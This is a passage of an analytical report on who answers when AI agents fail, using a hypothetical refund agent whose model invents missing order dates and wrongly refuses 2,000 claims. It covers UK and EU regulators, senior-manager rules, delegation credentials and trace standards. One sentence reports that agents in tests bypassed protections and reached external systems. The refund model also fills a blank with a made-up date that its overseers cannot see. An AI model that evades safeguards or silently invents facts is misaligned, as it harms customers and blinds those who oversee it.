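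The main objection is that a developer cannot foresee every use. The NTIA's report notes that some risks appear only after deployment, that deployers may retrain a model for their own purposes, and that people use systems in ways nobody intended. The Center for Data Innovation, in comments to the agency, wanted regulators to focus on the operators of AI systems because operators make the decisions that matter most to society. In the refund example, the developer could help explain how the model handles missing information, but not why the retailer refused a customer's claim.

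Many forums also lack authority over developers. The FCA regulates activities such as giving financial advice, and a company that only supplies a model may not carry out any of them. The FCA acknowledges that model providers can affect consumers without having obligations equivalent to those of regulated firms. According to *Report issued by the Mills Review*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, the FCA planned to review the limits of its powers within three to six months.

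UK financial regulation already reaches some suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators then oversee the services it provides to the sector, while the banks and insurers that use those services keep their own duties. This power might cover a model developer on which most banks had come to depend, but it would not help with 2,000 wrong refunds.

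### Dividing the duty by role

Many of the NTIA's commenters wanted each company to answer for its own part throughout the life of a system. The agency agreed that both developers and deployers should be accountable. Under its approach, developers would tell deployers a model's intended uses, and deployers would report back on the changes they made and what happened in practice, so that developers could adjust the model.

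This fits the refund example better than calling only one company, because each of the four would answer for its own lapse. The reports from deployers would matter too, because if a few of the 500 retailers had told the developer in April about invented dates, the developer could have warned the others before June.

The EU AI Act turns roles of this kind into law. It puts the heaviest duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It must manage the system's risks, test it and document it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. Developers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on their models what those models can and cannot do. A deployer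 that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes over the provider's duties.

An agent that decides refund claims is probably not high-risk under the Act, so most of these duties would not apply even if the retailer operated in France. The builder would still be entitled to the developer's information about the model, but that information might not cover the model's tendency to fill in missing dates. Medsker and Virmani complain that the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments, has pushed meaningful enforcement of the Act back to 2027 or 2028, and that the EU has withdrawn a separate proposed directive on AI liability.

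A scheme based on roles also has a weakness, because every company can reply that it did its part. The tool provider posted a notice on its website, the builder ran the tests in its contract, the developer published its documentation, and the retailer read that documentation. A customer who asks all four might receive four accurate answers and still not know why she hasn't received her refund. The roles can also overlap, since the NTIA counts a deployer that retrains a model as a developer of the resulting system. The agency left the details of how to divide responsibility to be worked out elsewhere.

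The three positions conflict less if the duty to answer a customer is separate from the duty to explain a particular fault. The deployer should answer the customer, because the customer can find the deployer and the deployer can correct her refund. Each company should have to explain its own role in the fault, either to the deployer or to a regulator. When many deployers report the same fault, a regulator has good reason to go to the developer first. Neither the UK regulators nor the NTIA offer measurements of which party to approach first to get faults repaired fastest, so the case for this arrangement rests on argument. Without the duties on suppliers, though, the deployer's account will go no further than saying that its supplier's system made an error.

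### Naming a person in advance

A forum that has found the right company still needs a person who can speak for that company. Thompson's idea of design responsibility gives named people the job of looking for defects before a failure. British financial regulation has done something similar since 2016 through the Senior Managers Regime, the government's response to the financial crisis. According to the FCA, the rules first covered 811 banks, building societies and credit unions, then extended to 546 insurers in December 2018 and to about 48,000 other firms a year later.

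A firm divides its important responsibilities among senior managers and applies to the regulator for approval of each manager. Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person has to answer for. Some entries come from a list the regulators prescribe, such as responsibility for the firm's system of certifying that its staff are fit for their jobs. Others describe parts of the business the person runs. A second document, the management responsibilities map, shows how the responsibilities fit together across the firm.

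Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their area, so they don't automatically break the rules when something goes wrong there. When judging those steps, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, considers factors including how long the person had been in the role and how much time there was to act (*PS12/26*, 2026).

A company that deploys someone else's agent is in a similar position to TSB, a British bank that moved its IT to a new system in 2018 with the help of an outside supplier. The migration went badly wrong, and the PRA and the FCA fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. The PRA then fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. He had been responsible for TSB's compliance with outsourcing rules and its relationship with the supplier. City AM's *TSB Bank's ex-chief information officer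 fined more than £80,000 over IT debacle* reported that he had not ensured TSB itself obtained sufficient assurance from the supplier before going ahead.

Abarca had to answer for what the bank had found out about the supplier, which was within his control, but not for the supplier's own mistakes. A forum could reasonably ask a manager who buys a refund agent the same kind of question, such as what they asked the builder about missing data and what the builder told them.

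Such penalties are rare. *Reference Case Number* FOI11771, the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, gives outcomes for 30 investigations into senior managers that the regulator closed from the start of 2022 into 2024. Two ended in a fine or public censure, 28 ended with no formal action, and none led to a ban. The FCA opened 12 such investigations in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but the reply lists only one for 2024. The law firm Ashurst found that the FCA opened seven between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them into chief executives.

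Critics take the figures as a sign of weakness. In Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*, the chairman of Bovill, a consultancy, accused the regulators of failing to use their powers. But there may also be few penalties because managers who expect to answer personally take more care. The PRA says the regime is widely thought to have made firms safer. The figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many failures there would have been without the regime. An investigation that ends without a penalty can also damage a career, which Bovens would count as a consequence.

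The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*, another law firm's briefing. Under rules that took effect in April 2026, a firm has up to six months to send the regulator an updated statement of responsibilities after a significant change. If there are several changes in that time, it need only send the latest version. The PRA refused one respondent's request to drop the requirement that statements be up to date "at all times", which matters for fast-changing systems such as agents. If responsibility for the refund agent passed through three managers between March and August, the regulator might receive only the third manager's name. To find out who was in charge in June, it would have to rely on the firm's own records.

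Larger changes may follow. As Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) explains, a bill before the House of Lords in July 2026 would remove statements of responsibilities from the legislation and let the regulators decide in their own rules when to require them. For some roles, a firm would only have to notify the regulator of an appointment instead of getting approval first, as it must now. The bill leaves most of the detail to the regulators, so its effect on accountability depends on the rules they write. Notification need not weaken the regime much, since the manager would still be subject to all its rules. Dropping the statements would do more harm, because a forum would again have to work out after a failure who had been in charge of what.

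AI agents strain the regime in another way. The FCA's review sorts uses of AI into five levels by what the human does, and the table applies these levels to the refund agent.

| Level | The human's role | The refund agent at this level | The FCA's view of the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Uses AI as a tool | An employee has it look up an order date | Works well |
| 2. Collaborator | Works together with AI | An employee and the agent prepare a decision between them | Works well |
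| 3. Consultant | Decides after AI makes a recommendation | The agent recommends refusal and an employee decides | Works well, if the employee challenges the agent effectively |
| 4. Approver | Authorises what AI has prepared | An employee signs off the agent's refusals | Oversight becomes harder |
| 5. Observer | Monitors AI as it acts within limits | The agent refuses small claims by itself and an employee watches the results | Meaningful human control becomes hard to demonstrate |

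At the fifth level, the firm still knows whose name is on the statement, but that person may struggle to show that she controlled anything. The regulated firms wanted clearer guidance from the FCA on which steps count as reasonable when an agent acts by itself, but did not ask it to change who answers. A few months earlier, the PRA had decided not to expand its own guidance on reasonable steps. A senior manager responsible for an agent therefore can't fully know what her duty requires, and could become a crumple zone if she is unlucky. She is still much better protected than the reviewer with 72 seconds per claim, because she can refuse to deploy the agent, insist on better tests or pay for more staff, and she answers for the steps she took rather than for every wrong date.

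The regime does not apply to ordinary retailers, but the retailer in the refund example could do something similar. It could give its operations director a one-page statement making her responsible for deciding which claims need no human review, obtaining assurance from the builder and acting on unusual patterns of complaints. A regulator investigating the refusals would then know whom to ask about the £100 threshold, and the director would have had a reason to think about the threshold beforehand.

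Her statement would not bind anyone at the builder, the tool provider or the developer. The regime crosses company boundaries in one situation. Executives at a parent company need approval if they have significant influence over the regulated firm, even if they work abroad, and the April reforms extended this to controlling owners who influence its daily management. The reasoning is that people who influence a firm should be accountable. A model developer can also have a good deal of influence over how a bank treats its customers, but its executives stay outside the regime because it belongs to a different group.

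### Treating a group of agents as one entity

If no company in the chain can account for the whole system, the law could perhaps create an entity that can. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider this possibility in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) for large networks of agents that pass work to one another. They argue that there may be no single agent fully responsible for what such a network does. Working out how much each step contributed to a result is hard even with one agent, and harder with many. They cite company law as a precedent because it makes the firm liable as one legal entity, so outsiders usually don't have to find the employee at fault. They suggest that lawyers and engineers could create comparable structures for groups of agents.

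The proposal applies the corporate strategy to a group of agents instead of an organisation. One advantage is that if the retailer's refund agent and the courier's delivery agent formed a registered entity, a customer could claim against it without finding out which agent had got her date wrong.

A firm can answer to a forum, however, because it has a registered name and address, money that a court can reach, directors whom a court can summon, and a record of who belongs to it as its membership changes. A group of agents has none of these by itself. The refund agent might work with the courier's agent on one claim and a payment company's agent on the next. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that owners can delete, copy and restart agents, and that agents can create sub-agents. It would be hard to say which of them had belonged to the entity on the day of a particular refusal.

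The owners could supply what is missing by registering the group, paying money into it, appointing a human director and keeping a list of its member agents. The group would then be very like an ordinary company, with the same advantages and drawbacks. The main drawback is limited liability, which normally protects a company's owners from having to pay its debts. If the four companies in the refund example had put £10,000 into the group, its 2,000 customers would get £5 each instead of £60, and the companies that made the mistakes could keep the rest of their money.

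An entity with enough capital or insurance would avoid that result, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend insurance for markets in which agents trade. But to explain what happened, its director would still have to ask the builder about the missing check and the developer about the invented dates, just as the retailer's chief executive does now, and would need some power to make them reply. The researchers also want reliable ways to identify every agent that contributed to a harmful act, so they do not expect a single legal entity to make tracing unnecessary. The idea is most promising for a stable group of companies that run agents together, share the profits and agree to open their records to a common director. The four companies behind the refund agent have no such arrangement, and two of them may not know that the retailer exists.

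## What a body needs in order to act as a forum

Suppose the customer in the refund example has found the retailer, and its operations director has explained why nobody reviewed small claims. Someone still has to question the other three companies and be able to insist on answers. Bovens describes five kinds of forum that public bodies answer to: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. Each kind wants different information and judges by different standards. All five already deal with AI in some way, but each lacks something it would need to hold a chain of companies to account.

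### Five kinds of forum

In political accountability, those who hold delegated power answer to those who delegated it. Voters elect a parliament, which entrusts authority to ministers, who pass some of it on to officials and agencies. AI companies do not hold power delegated by voters, so parliament mostly reaches them indirectly, by questioning the ministers and regulators who supervise them. In June 2026, according to DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026), the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum discussed their work on AI at a breakfast with a parliamentary group. Members of parliament could hear an account there and respond to it. But nobody at such an event has to justify a particular decision, least of all the industry experts in the audience, and no formal judgement or consequence follows.

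Courts are the clearest kind of forum, because they judge conduct against detailed legal standards. In 2024 Air Canada had to answer to a Canadian tribunal for wrong fare advice that its website chatbot had given a passenger. The tribunal rejected the airline's arguments and ordered it to pay, so all seven elements were present between the passenger and the airline. But a court normally hears only the parties in front of it. A customer suing a retailer over £60 has no reason to bring in the company that supplies the retailer's order dates.

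Administrative forums include audit offices, ombudsmen and independent regulators. In October 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents, after reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached external systems. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, stresses that these were enquiries and that the ICO had found nobody in breach. The ICO had organisations to question and a subject to question them about, but it had not yet passed judgement or imposed formal consequences. It also reported that ten of the largest model developers had made or promised changes to how they protect data, which suggests that a regulator can influence conduct before it imposes any penalty. But it acknowledged that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and it was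 raising the limits of the law with the government. A regulator that is unsure how its rules apply will find it hard to pass judgement, even if it receives full answers.

In a professional forum, the profession writes a code that binds its members, and a tribunal of their peers decides whether someone has broken it. Most people who build AI agents need no licence from such a body, so it cannot punish them by taking away their membership. Companies have made some joint promises instead. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes a voluntary document from the White House and some of the leading AI companies as a path towards a standard of self-regulation. Peers could judge builders against a shared standard. But a voluntary document does not bind companies that do not sign it, and a standard for the most advanced models may not cover how a builder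 checks incoming dates.

Customers, charities and campaign groups make up the social forums. Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates must have the tool independently audited for bias, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Candidates and campaigners can read the summary and criticise the employer, but the law does not oblige the employer to answer their questions or justify itself to them, and the main consequence they can bring about is bad publicity.

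Bovens noticed a similar weakness in public bodies that report to citizens. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK published their reports online, and there was little evidence that many parents acted on them. Yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Publication can evidently have some effect even if few readers respond.

### Six capacities for dealing with a chain

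A forum would need jurisdiction over all four companies to deal with the whole refund example, because a company can ignore a forum that has no authority over it. That authority can be uncertain, as it is in data protection law. SCL's *When AI Acts*, from a UK association for technology lawyers, points out that different organisations may supply an agent's model, tools and data, which makes it much harder to tell a controller from a processor. A tool provider that handles only order numbers and dates might argue that it is neither.

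Some regulators already address companies beyond their usual reach. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, though expectations are weaker than duties. A forum without full authority over a supplier can sometimes work through a company it does have authority over. For example, it could tell the retailer to obtain the builder's test results, and hold the retailer at fault if its contract gave it no right to them.

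The forum also needs the power to compel records, because each company holds evidence that the others lack. If everyone except the model developer cooperated, the forum could establish that the model filled in missing dates, but not whether the developer had seen the same behaviour in its own tests a year earlier. The developer's share of the blame depends heavily on that. A penalty for withholding the test records would meet Lindberg's condition for accountability even if the forum could not punish the fault itself.

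Without technical skill, a forum can ask a reasonable question and learn nothing from a truthful answer. An official might ask the retailer whether its agent was working properly in June. The retailer could look at its dashboard and say yes, because the agent had processed every claim without an error message. An official with technical skill could instead ask what the software passed to the model when the software could not read a date. The DRCF reports that regulators are experimenting with "monitoring agents" to verify compliance. Such an agent could read far more traces than a person, but if it ran on the same model as the refund agent, it might also accept the invented dates as valid.

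Independence matters most when the forum passes judgement. An auditor may hesitate to criticise a client that chooses and pays it, and a forum that relies on the expertise of those it judges can be just as dependent. *Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) quotes Koppell's view that government-sponsored enterprises can be strong enough "effectively to control their own controllers". A regulator that could read a developer's logs only with the developer's help would have a similar problem.

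Affected people need to be able to start the process without first working out which company was at fault. They also need the forum to compare their complaints. If one customer in a hundred complains, the forum receives 20 complaints about £60 each. An official who handles them one at a time sees only small disputes about deadlines, but if she sorts them by retailer and month, she can see that something went wrong in June.

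Finally, the body must be able to bring about consequences for each company at fault, even if another body imposes them. If only the retailer faces a penalty, the tool provider has little reason to announce its next format change.

A UK customer has several places to turn, and none of them has all six capacities in full.

| Capacity | Small claims court | ICO | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The companies that the customer sues | Companies that handle personal data | None, although she can ask anyone |
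| Records | Mostly the documents each side relies on | Can demand information from companies it regulates | Leaks and voluntary answers |
| Technical skill | A judge; experts only with permission | Specialist staff | Varies |
| Independence | Strong | Strong in law | Depends partly on owners and advertisers |
| Access | Open to anyone who pays the fee | Open to complaints | She chooses her stories |
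| Consequences | Payment to this customer | Fines and orders, but no compensation | Bad publicity |

The bodies do not all lack the same things, so they can help one another. A journalist who collects similar stories from 30 customers could give the ICO a reason to demand the trace, and the ICO's findings could help a customer in court.

### Why forums leave their powers unused

A body can have all six capacities and still do very little. Much research on public accountability starts from the worry that a public agency will drift away from what parliament or ministers wanted, and assumes that parliament and ministers are trying to find out whether it has. Schillemans and Busuioc (2015), in *Predicting public sector accountability*, argue that this is a poor guide to what happens. They draw on earlier findings in which a drifting agency was often not the problem, and shift attention to "forum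 drift", in which the forum neglects its part. Some regulatory agencies, for example, give more information than the law requires. More disclosure rules would not help much in such cases, because what is missing is someone who reads the information and asks about it.

Formal powers are therefore a poor measure of accountability. In *The Accountability Cube*, Brandsma and Schillemans (2013) try to map how intense accountability is in practice, using three dimensions of information, discussion and consequences. A regulator that receives a 300-page report from a model developer, asks nothing about it and can impose a large fine would be high on information, low on discussion and high on possible consequences. A campaign group that argues with the developer every month, but has no access to records and no power to punish, would have the opposite pattern. The regulator has much more formal power,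 but the developer may have to do more explaining to the campaigners.

Drawing on a field study of eight boards that oversee Dutch public agencies, Bovens and colleagues describe boards that had a lot of information but were reluctant to use their formal powers, preferring informal influence. The minister appoints a board's members, who must approve major financial decisions, judge the agency independently and advise its managers. The boards met about once every two months. Managers told them about nearly everything the agencies did, but discussion centred on political and financial risks and on internal governance, and it dealt more with future plans than with past performance. When managers came into conflict with the minister, the board tended to side with the managers. One manager described the board's contribution as mostly feedback.

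Most interviewees nevertheless thought they answered to their board. It had links to the minister, and managers said they would never neglect it. Eight boards in one country cannot show how common this behaviour is, and good advice may have prevented some mistakes. But someone harmed by one of the agencies would get little from a board that preferred to smooth things over.

Regulators of AI have some of the same reasons to hold back. A regulator that wants companies to talk to it early may not want to punish what they reveal. The DRCF's members also say that regulation should enable innovation, and the CMA describes economic growth as its end goal. A regulator with these aims can still question a company, but it has reasons to prefer talking privately.

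A body may also be inactive because violations are hard to detect, as they are under Local Law 144, which New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces. A candidate who receives no notice may not know that a tool scored her, so an employer that ignores the law completely is likely to attract fewer complaints than one that follows it badly. Searching employers' websites doesn't reliably identify violations either, because a company with no published audit may be breaking the law or may not use a tool that the law covers. The company is the first to decide whether the law covers its tool, and the department can check that decision only by asking for details of how the company hires. If the department waits for complaints, it could receive few in a year whether or not employers comply.

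### Three standards for judging an arrangement

Whether the Dutch boards worked well depends on what accountability is for. Bovens and colleagues offer three standards, each with its own test questions. They wrote them for public authorities, so the last column of the table adapts them to companies.

| Standard | What accountability should achieve | A test for the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Elected representatives can monitor those who act under their authority and change what they do | Does parliament learn how well regulators protect customers from faulty agents, and can it make them do better? |
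| Constitutional | A forum with strong investigative powers and credible sanctions prevents or uncovers abuses of power | Can the forum obtain all four companies' records, and would its penalties deter a company from hiding a fault? |
| Learning | Regular feedback and discussion make the actor more effective | Do the companies find out why the dates were wrong and repair the fault before it recurs? |

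The boards came closest to meeting the learning standard. They gave managers informed criticism while plans could still change, but their closeness to the managers made them poorly suited to guarding against abuse.

The standards can conflict, especially the constitutional and learning ones. For example, an engineer at the agent builder might realise in June that her software never checked for unreadable dates. In a safe setting, she would tell the other companies at once and they could stop the refusals that day. If her admission might cost the builder £120,000, its lawyers would probably tell her to keep quiet. But if admitting faults never cost the builder anything, it would have less reason to write the check in the first place. According to Bovens and colleagues, a forum should be strong enough for actors to anticipate its questions and safe enough for them not to become defensive. They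 concede that this balance has proved very hard to achieve.

They do not rank the standards and recommend using all of them together. A forum for AI companies could partly reconcile two of them by punishing concealment more heavily than the original mistake. The builder would then have a reason to write the check and a stronger reason to admit forgetting it.

Schillemans later corrected part of the 2008 article. For *The Public Accountability Review* (2013), he and his assistants analysed 210 papers from 40 journals in six disciplines. Very few of the papers on public administration and European governance focused on learning, and the Utrecht group itself wrote some of those. He still considers learning a valid standard, but he withdrew the claim that it was among the most important in the literature. There may be less evidence that accountability makes organisations learn than the inclusion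 of learning among the three standards implies.

### The problem of many eyes

Adding forums can fill gaps, but it also creates the problem of many eyes, in which one actor answers to several forums that apply different standards. Bovens cites Koppell's term for the result, "multiple accountabilities disorder", which comes from an article on ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. An organisation may try to obey its overseers, please its users and follow its own rules at once, and fail at each because the demands conflict.

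Bovens and colleagues give four signs of accountability overload: the demands take an extraordinary amount of time, many of the criteria contradict one another, the standards go far beyond good practice in comparable organisations, or the standards encourage people to meet the measure at the expense of the work. University administrators, for instance, have complained that overlapping assessments each require their own reports and preparatory meetings. An organisation can become better at satisfying its forums without becoming better at its job. A retailer might produce excellent reports on how many decisions its reviewers approved, while the reviewers still had 72 seconds for each decision.

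Conflicting demands may be a bigger problem than the number of forums. Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022), in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, argue that such conflicts are the main difficulty and can come from several forums or from a single one. The ICO's data protection demands may conflict in this way. It wants organisations to keep logs that let someone trace what an agent did, but also to use no more personal data than they need. A builder could keep every customer message for two years in case of an investigation, or delete the messages after a week to protect privacy, and the ICO could criticise either choice. A careful builder might satisfy the ICO by keeping order dates and tool calls and removing names.

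Schillemans, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Conflictual Accountability*, surveyed the chief executives of public agencies in seven countries. The executives found conflicting demands a major challenge. Where demands conflicted, political overseers tended to exert more control, agencies tended to build support among outside groups, and both sides had more contact and processed more information. The survey shows that these things occur together, but not that the conflict caused them. It also covers public agencies, which, unlike a small AI company, usually cannot leave the market if the demands become too much.

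Small companies already find some of the rules hard to follow. In the DRCF's discussions with firms about agents, participants said data protection and privacy requirements could take a long time to work through, and that small organisations and sole traders especially needed clearer guidance. A large model developer can assign a separate team to each regulator, while a builder with six employees might have to stop work on the missing check to answer regulators' questions about it.

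A chain of companies overseen by several regulators has both many hands and many eyes. Four companies and four regulators make 16 possible relationships. The regulators may duplicate each other's work, but they can just as easily leave a gap. If the consumer regulator questions the retailer and the data protection regulator questions the developer, each company may blame the one the other regulator is questioning. The 20 complaints in the earlier calculation would also look less alarming if each regulator received only five.

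### The UK's four digital regulators

The DRCF exists partly to prevent such gaps. According to its March 2026 paper, a single retail assistant could raise concerns for all four members at once.

| Regulator | Relevant responsibilities | Possible question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | Consumer protection and competition | Did the retailer refuse refunds to which customers were entitled? |
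| ICO | Data protection, including accuracy and automated decisions | Why did the agent use false order dates, and could customers contest them? |
| FCA | Financial services | Did the agent handle a regulated product, such as credit for a purchase? |
| Ofcom | Communications, online safety and some network security | Did the agent or a service it used fall under any of these rules? |

In the refund example, the CMA and the ICO have obvious questions to ask, while the FCA and Ofcom probably have none. Even with only two regulators, the retailer might have to explain the same false date twice, because it is evidence of a wrongful refusal for the CMA and of inaccurate data for the ICO. Their demands would be compatible, however, since the retailer could both pay the refunds and correct the dates.

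On 30 October 2026 the members issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, such as Meta's Muse, which act for individual consumers. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains that the regulators are preparing for wider use of these agents in the UK. The statement describes their current work, how they will continue to cooperate and how existing law applies to personal agents. CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* adds that this cooperation includes working with the government. According to Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), the statement's main point is that the law still applies to AI agents, particularly for companies that offer them to consumers.

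The retailer's refund agent acts for a business, so it is not a personal agent, but a customer could send her own agent to claim the refund. The chain would then include a second agent builder and perhaps a second model developer, and the customer might not know whether her agent had sent the wrong date or the retailer's had invented it. Applying existing law to both agents would give regulators a basis for asking which one made the error, but would not by itself determine which to examine first.

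The regulators followed the statement with a joint letter to ministers, including the Chancellor, on 16 November. In it they reported on their coordinated work and set out what they expected of companies launching personal agents (DRCF, 2026). They also complained, in a passage Loosemore quotes, that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Forum drift is therefore only part of the difficulty, because some companies are slow to come forward even when the forums want to hear from them. A company might also speak openly to one regulator and tell another very little, which is harder to do when the regulators share what they have been told.

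Loosemore also points out that personal agents will use public services on behalf of citizens, which is outside the regulators' main concern. He knew of no senior figure in government who had published a position on how those services should respond. Four regulators can watch the same shopping agent, but nobody has clearly taken charge of agents that fill in benefit claims, even though a wrong decision about a benefit can matter far more than a refund.

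Despite its name, the DRCF is not a forum in Bovens's sense. It calls itself a voluntary forum for collaboration (DRCF, 2026), and it brings regulators together without replacing them. A company accounts to the CMA or the ICO, and only that regulator can pass a binding judgement or impose a penalty. In the letter to ministers, the four regulators were closer to being actors, since they were reporting on their own work. Ministers would have to question them about it to complete the accountability relationship.

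The DRCF can still make its members better forums. Ashurst describes regulators sharing their monitoring of new technology, analysing scenarios together and coordinating contact with outside groups. Most of this work prepares for future problems. In a case like the refund example, the members would also need to pool complaints, agree on one set of questions and choose a lead regulator. The retailer could then give one full account instead of two partial ones, and the lead regulator would know it could not leave the awkward questions to another regulator.

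### The division of powers in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build with those models. Data protection authorities in each country separately enforce the rules on personal data. If the retailer operated in France, the Commission would be the natural body to ask the developer about its model, and French authorities could question the retailer about its customers.

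A single supervisor for model developers is well suited to handling a fault that 500 retailers share. The UK has no equivalent. The ICO can question developers, as it did in October, but only about data protection.

The EU's arrangement is weaker when a fault involves both a model and the system around it. The invented dates reached customers because the developer's model generated them and the builder's software allowed it to. An authority that examined only the model might blame the builder for passing on incomplete data, while one that examined only the software might blame the developer for a model that produces false information. The two authorities would have to share evidence to reach a sound judgement, much as the UK regulators must.

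Companies that operate in both the UK and the EU face both arrangements. According to Ashurst, the DRCF's March paper says the growing divergence between the two will significantly affect how these companies plan for compliance. A retailer with shops in Leeds and Lille could have to explain the same date error to the CMA, the ICO and their French counterparts, while the developer explains it to the Commission.

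## Giving an account of what an agent did

Even if the CMA and the ICO agreed on one set of questions about the 2,000 refused refunds, and all four companies were willing to answer, the companies could explain only what they could reconstruct. A clerk who had refused a refund could tell her manager what she had read and why she decided as she did. An agent leaves records instead, and when a chain of companies is involved, no one holds all of those records.

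### What a forum has to reconstruct

In one claim, a customer orders a coat on 9 June and asks for her money back on 20 June, within an assumed 30-day refund period. Because of the format change, the order reaches the model with a blank date. The model fills in 2 April, which makes the order seem 79 days old, so the agent refuses the claim.

To explain this refusal, a forum has to establish who authorised the agent to decide claims, which model version and instructions it ran on, which tools it called, what they returned and who approved the result. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of failed agent runs that gives an idea of how much a complete record contains. For each step, the dataset records which component acted, everything it received, what it produced and, where available, the raw log of its tool calls. It also includes each system's configuration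 and code. One research team ran those systems and could record all of this itself, but the refund agent's records are scattered.

| What the forum needs to know | Where the answer is | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Who let the agent decide claims, and within what limits | Settings, contract, internal emails about the £100 threshold | Retailer |
| Which instructions and software ran in June | Version history | Agent builder |
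| Which model version ran, and how it differed from the last | Version name in each request; release notes and test results | Builder has the name, developer has the rest |
| What the order service returned | Raw replies; record of the format change | Builder, if it saved the replies; tool provider |
| What the model received and produced | Text of each request and response | Builder; developer, if it keeps the text |
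| Who approved the refusal | Approval log, which is empty | Retailer |
| When the customer really ordered | Sales records, receipt | Retailer, customer |

No company could explain the refusal from its own records. The retailer's dashboard shows an order date of 2 April and a refusal that follows the refund policy. The tool provider's log shows that its service received an order number and returned the correct date without an error. The developer may be able to see that the request had no date and the response did, but not that 2 April was wrong.

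The builder comes closest to giving a full account, because its software handled both the service's reply and the model's response. But even a perfect trace from the builder would not contain the retailer's decision to stop reviewing small claims. A trace records the steps that took place, and the important fact here is the missing review. An investigator would have to look for the retailer's decision in emails or meeting minutes.

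Someone also has to match the claim across the four sets of records. The retailer and the tool provider can both search by order number, but the developer may have recorded the request only under a number it assigned. Unless the builder stored the two numbers together, investigators could have all the evidence and still be unable to link the records.

### Proving who sent an agent and what it was allowed to do

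One technical aid is an identifier for the agent. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single conversation, an identifier linked to information about the system. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and other co-authors treat "identity binding", which ties an agent to a person or organisation that the law can reach, as a separate function. An identifier can show that the same agent handled all 2,000 claims, but without identity binding the forum has nobody to question.

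An identifier that anyone can copy proves little, so some developers add a digital signature. The sender creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. If someone alters the message, the check fails. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signs its requests to websites. A shop can use the signature to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not that the request was sensible or that the user wanted it.

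Delegation credentials address the question of authority. Tobin South and colleagues set out a scheme in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) that extends the protocols behind "log in with" buttons on websites. In the refund example it would work roughly as follows:

1. The retailer's operations director logs in, and an identity service issues a signed token confirming who she is.
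2. The refund agent has a token of its own, which identifies and describes it.
3. The director issues a third token linking the other two. It states what the agent may do, such as deciding claims of up to £100 until 30 September.
4. When the agent contacts the payment service, the service checks the signatures, the limits and the expiry date before it acts.

A forum could then prove that the director, or someone using her key, gave this agent this power on a particular day. That would answer the first question in the table, and the forum would not have to argue about who was in charge. Signed payment mandates are meant to do something similar for purchases.

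However, the credential would not have prevented any of the wrongful refusals. All 2,000 claims were under £100, so the agent always stayed within its authority and would have passed every check. The credential would not have led investigators to the tool provider either, because the order service supplied information and received no authority from anyone. Delegation credentials help much more when an agent does something nobody allowed it to do than when it does its permitted job badly.

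Credentials are also useful only if other companies' software can read them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and according to Shapira and colleagues, its priorities include agent identity, authorisation and security. Common standards in these areas would make it easier to establish who sent an agent and what it was allowed to do, but they would not determine how much a company has to record about the agent's decisions.

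### Keeping traces that can explain a failure

Shared trace formats are supposed to fill that gap. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and OpenInference extends it to AI applications. If the builder and the tool provider both used one of them, an investigator could read their records side by side.

The format alone does not guarantee a useful record. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) generated 312 artificial traces, 216 of them with a planted fault. In each faulty run, one component selected a reference to the wrong record. Later components carried out the mistaken instruction correctly, and a final check detected that the wrong record had changed. Five AI models had to decide whether something had gone wrong and find the step where it began.

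With complete traces, the models found the step where a failure began between 33.8 and 97.2 per cent of the time. Zhu and Pu then cut the traces down to the general-purpose fields that fit directly into OpenTelemetry or OpenInference. The models still detected almost every failure, but none found its origin more than 0.5 per cent of the time. About 99 per cent of their answers identified the later step where the damage became visible. The content of the decision mattered most. When Zhu and Pu removed only that, no model found the origin of any failure.

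The traces were artificial, and most contained the same kind of fault. Companies can also record more than the minimum fields. But when the content was missing, the five models did no better on real failures from Chen and colleagues' dataset. They found the decisive step in 9.6 to 24.3 per cent of these cases with the content and in none without it.

A minimal trace of the refund agent would be even less informative. The agent had no final check to detect the failure, so every step would appear successful. A useful trace has to include the service's raw reply, the date the software passed to the model, and the date the model used. With those three entries for one claim, a competent engineer could probably find the fault in minutes.

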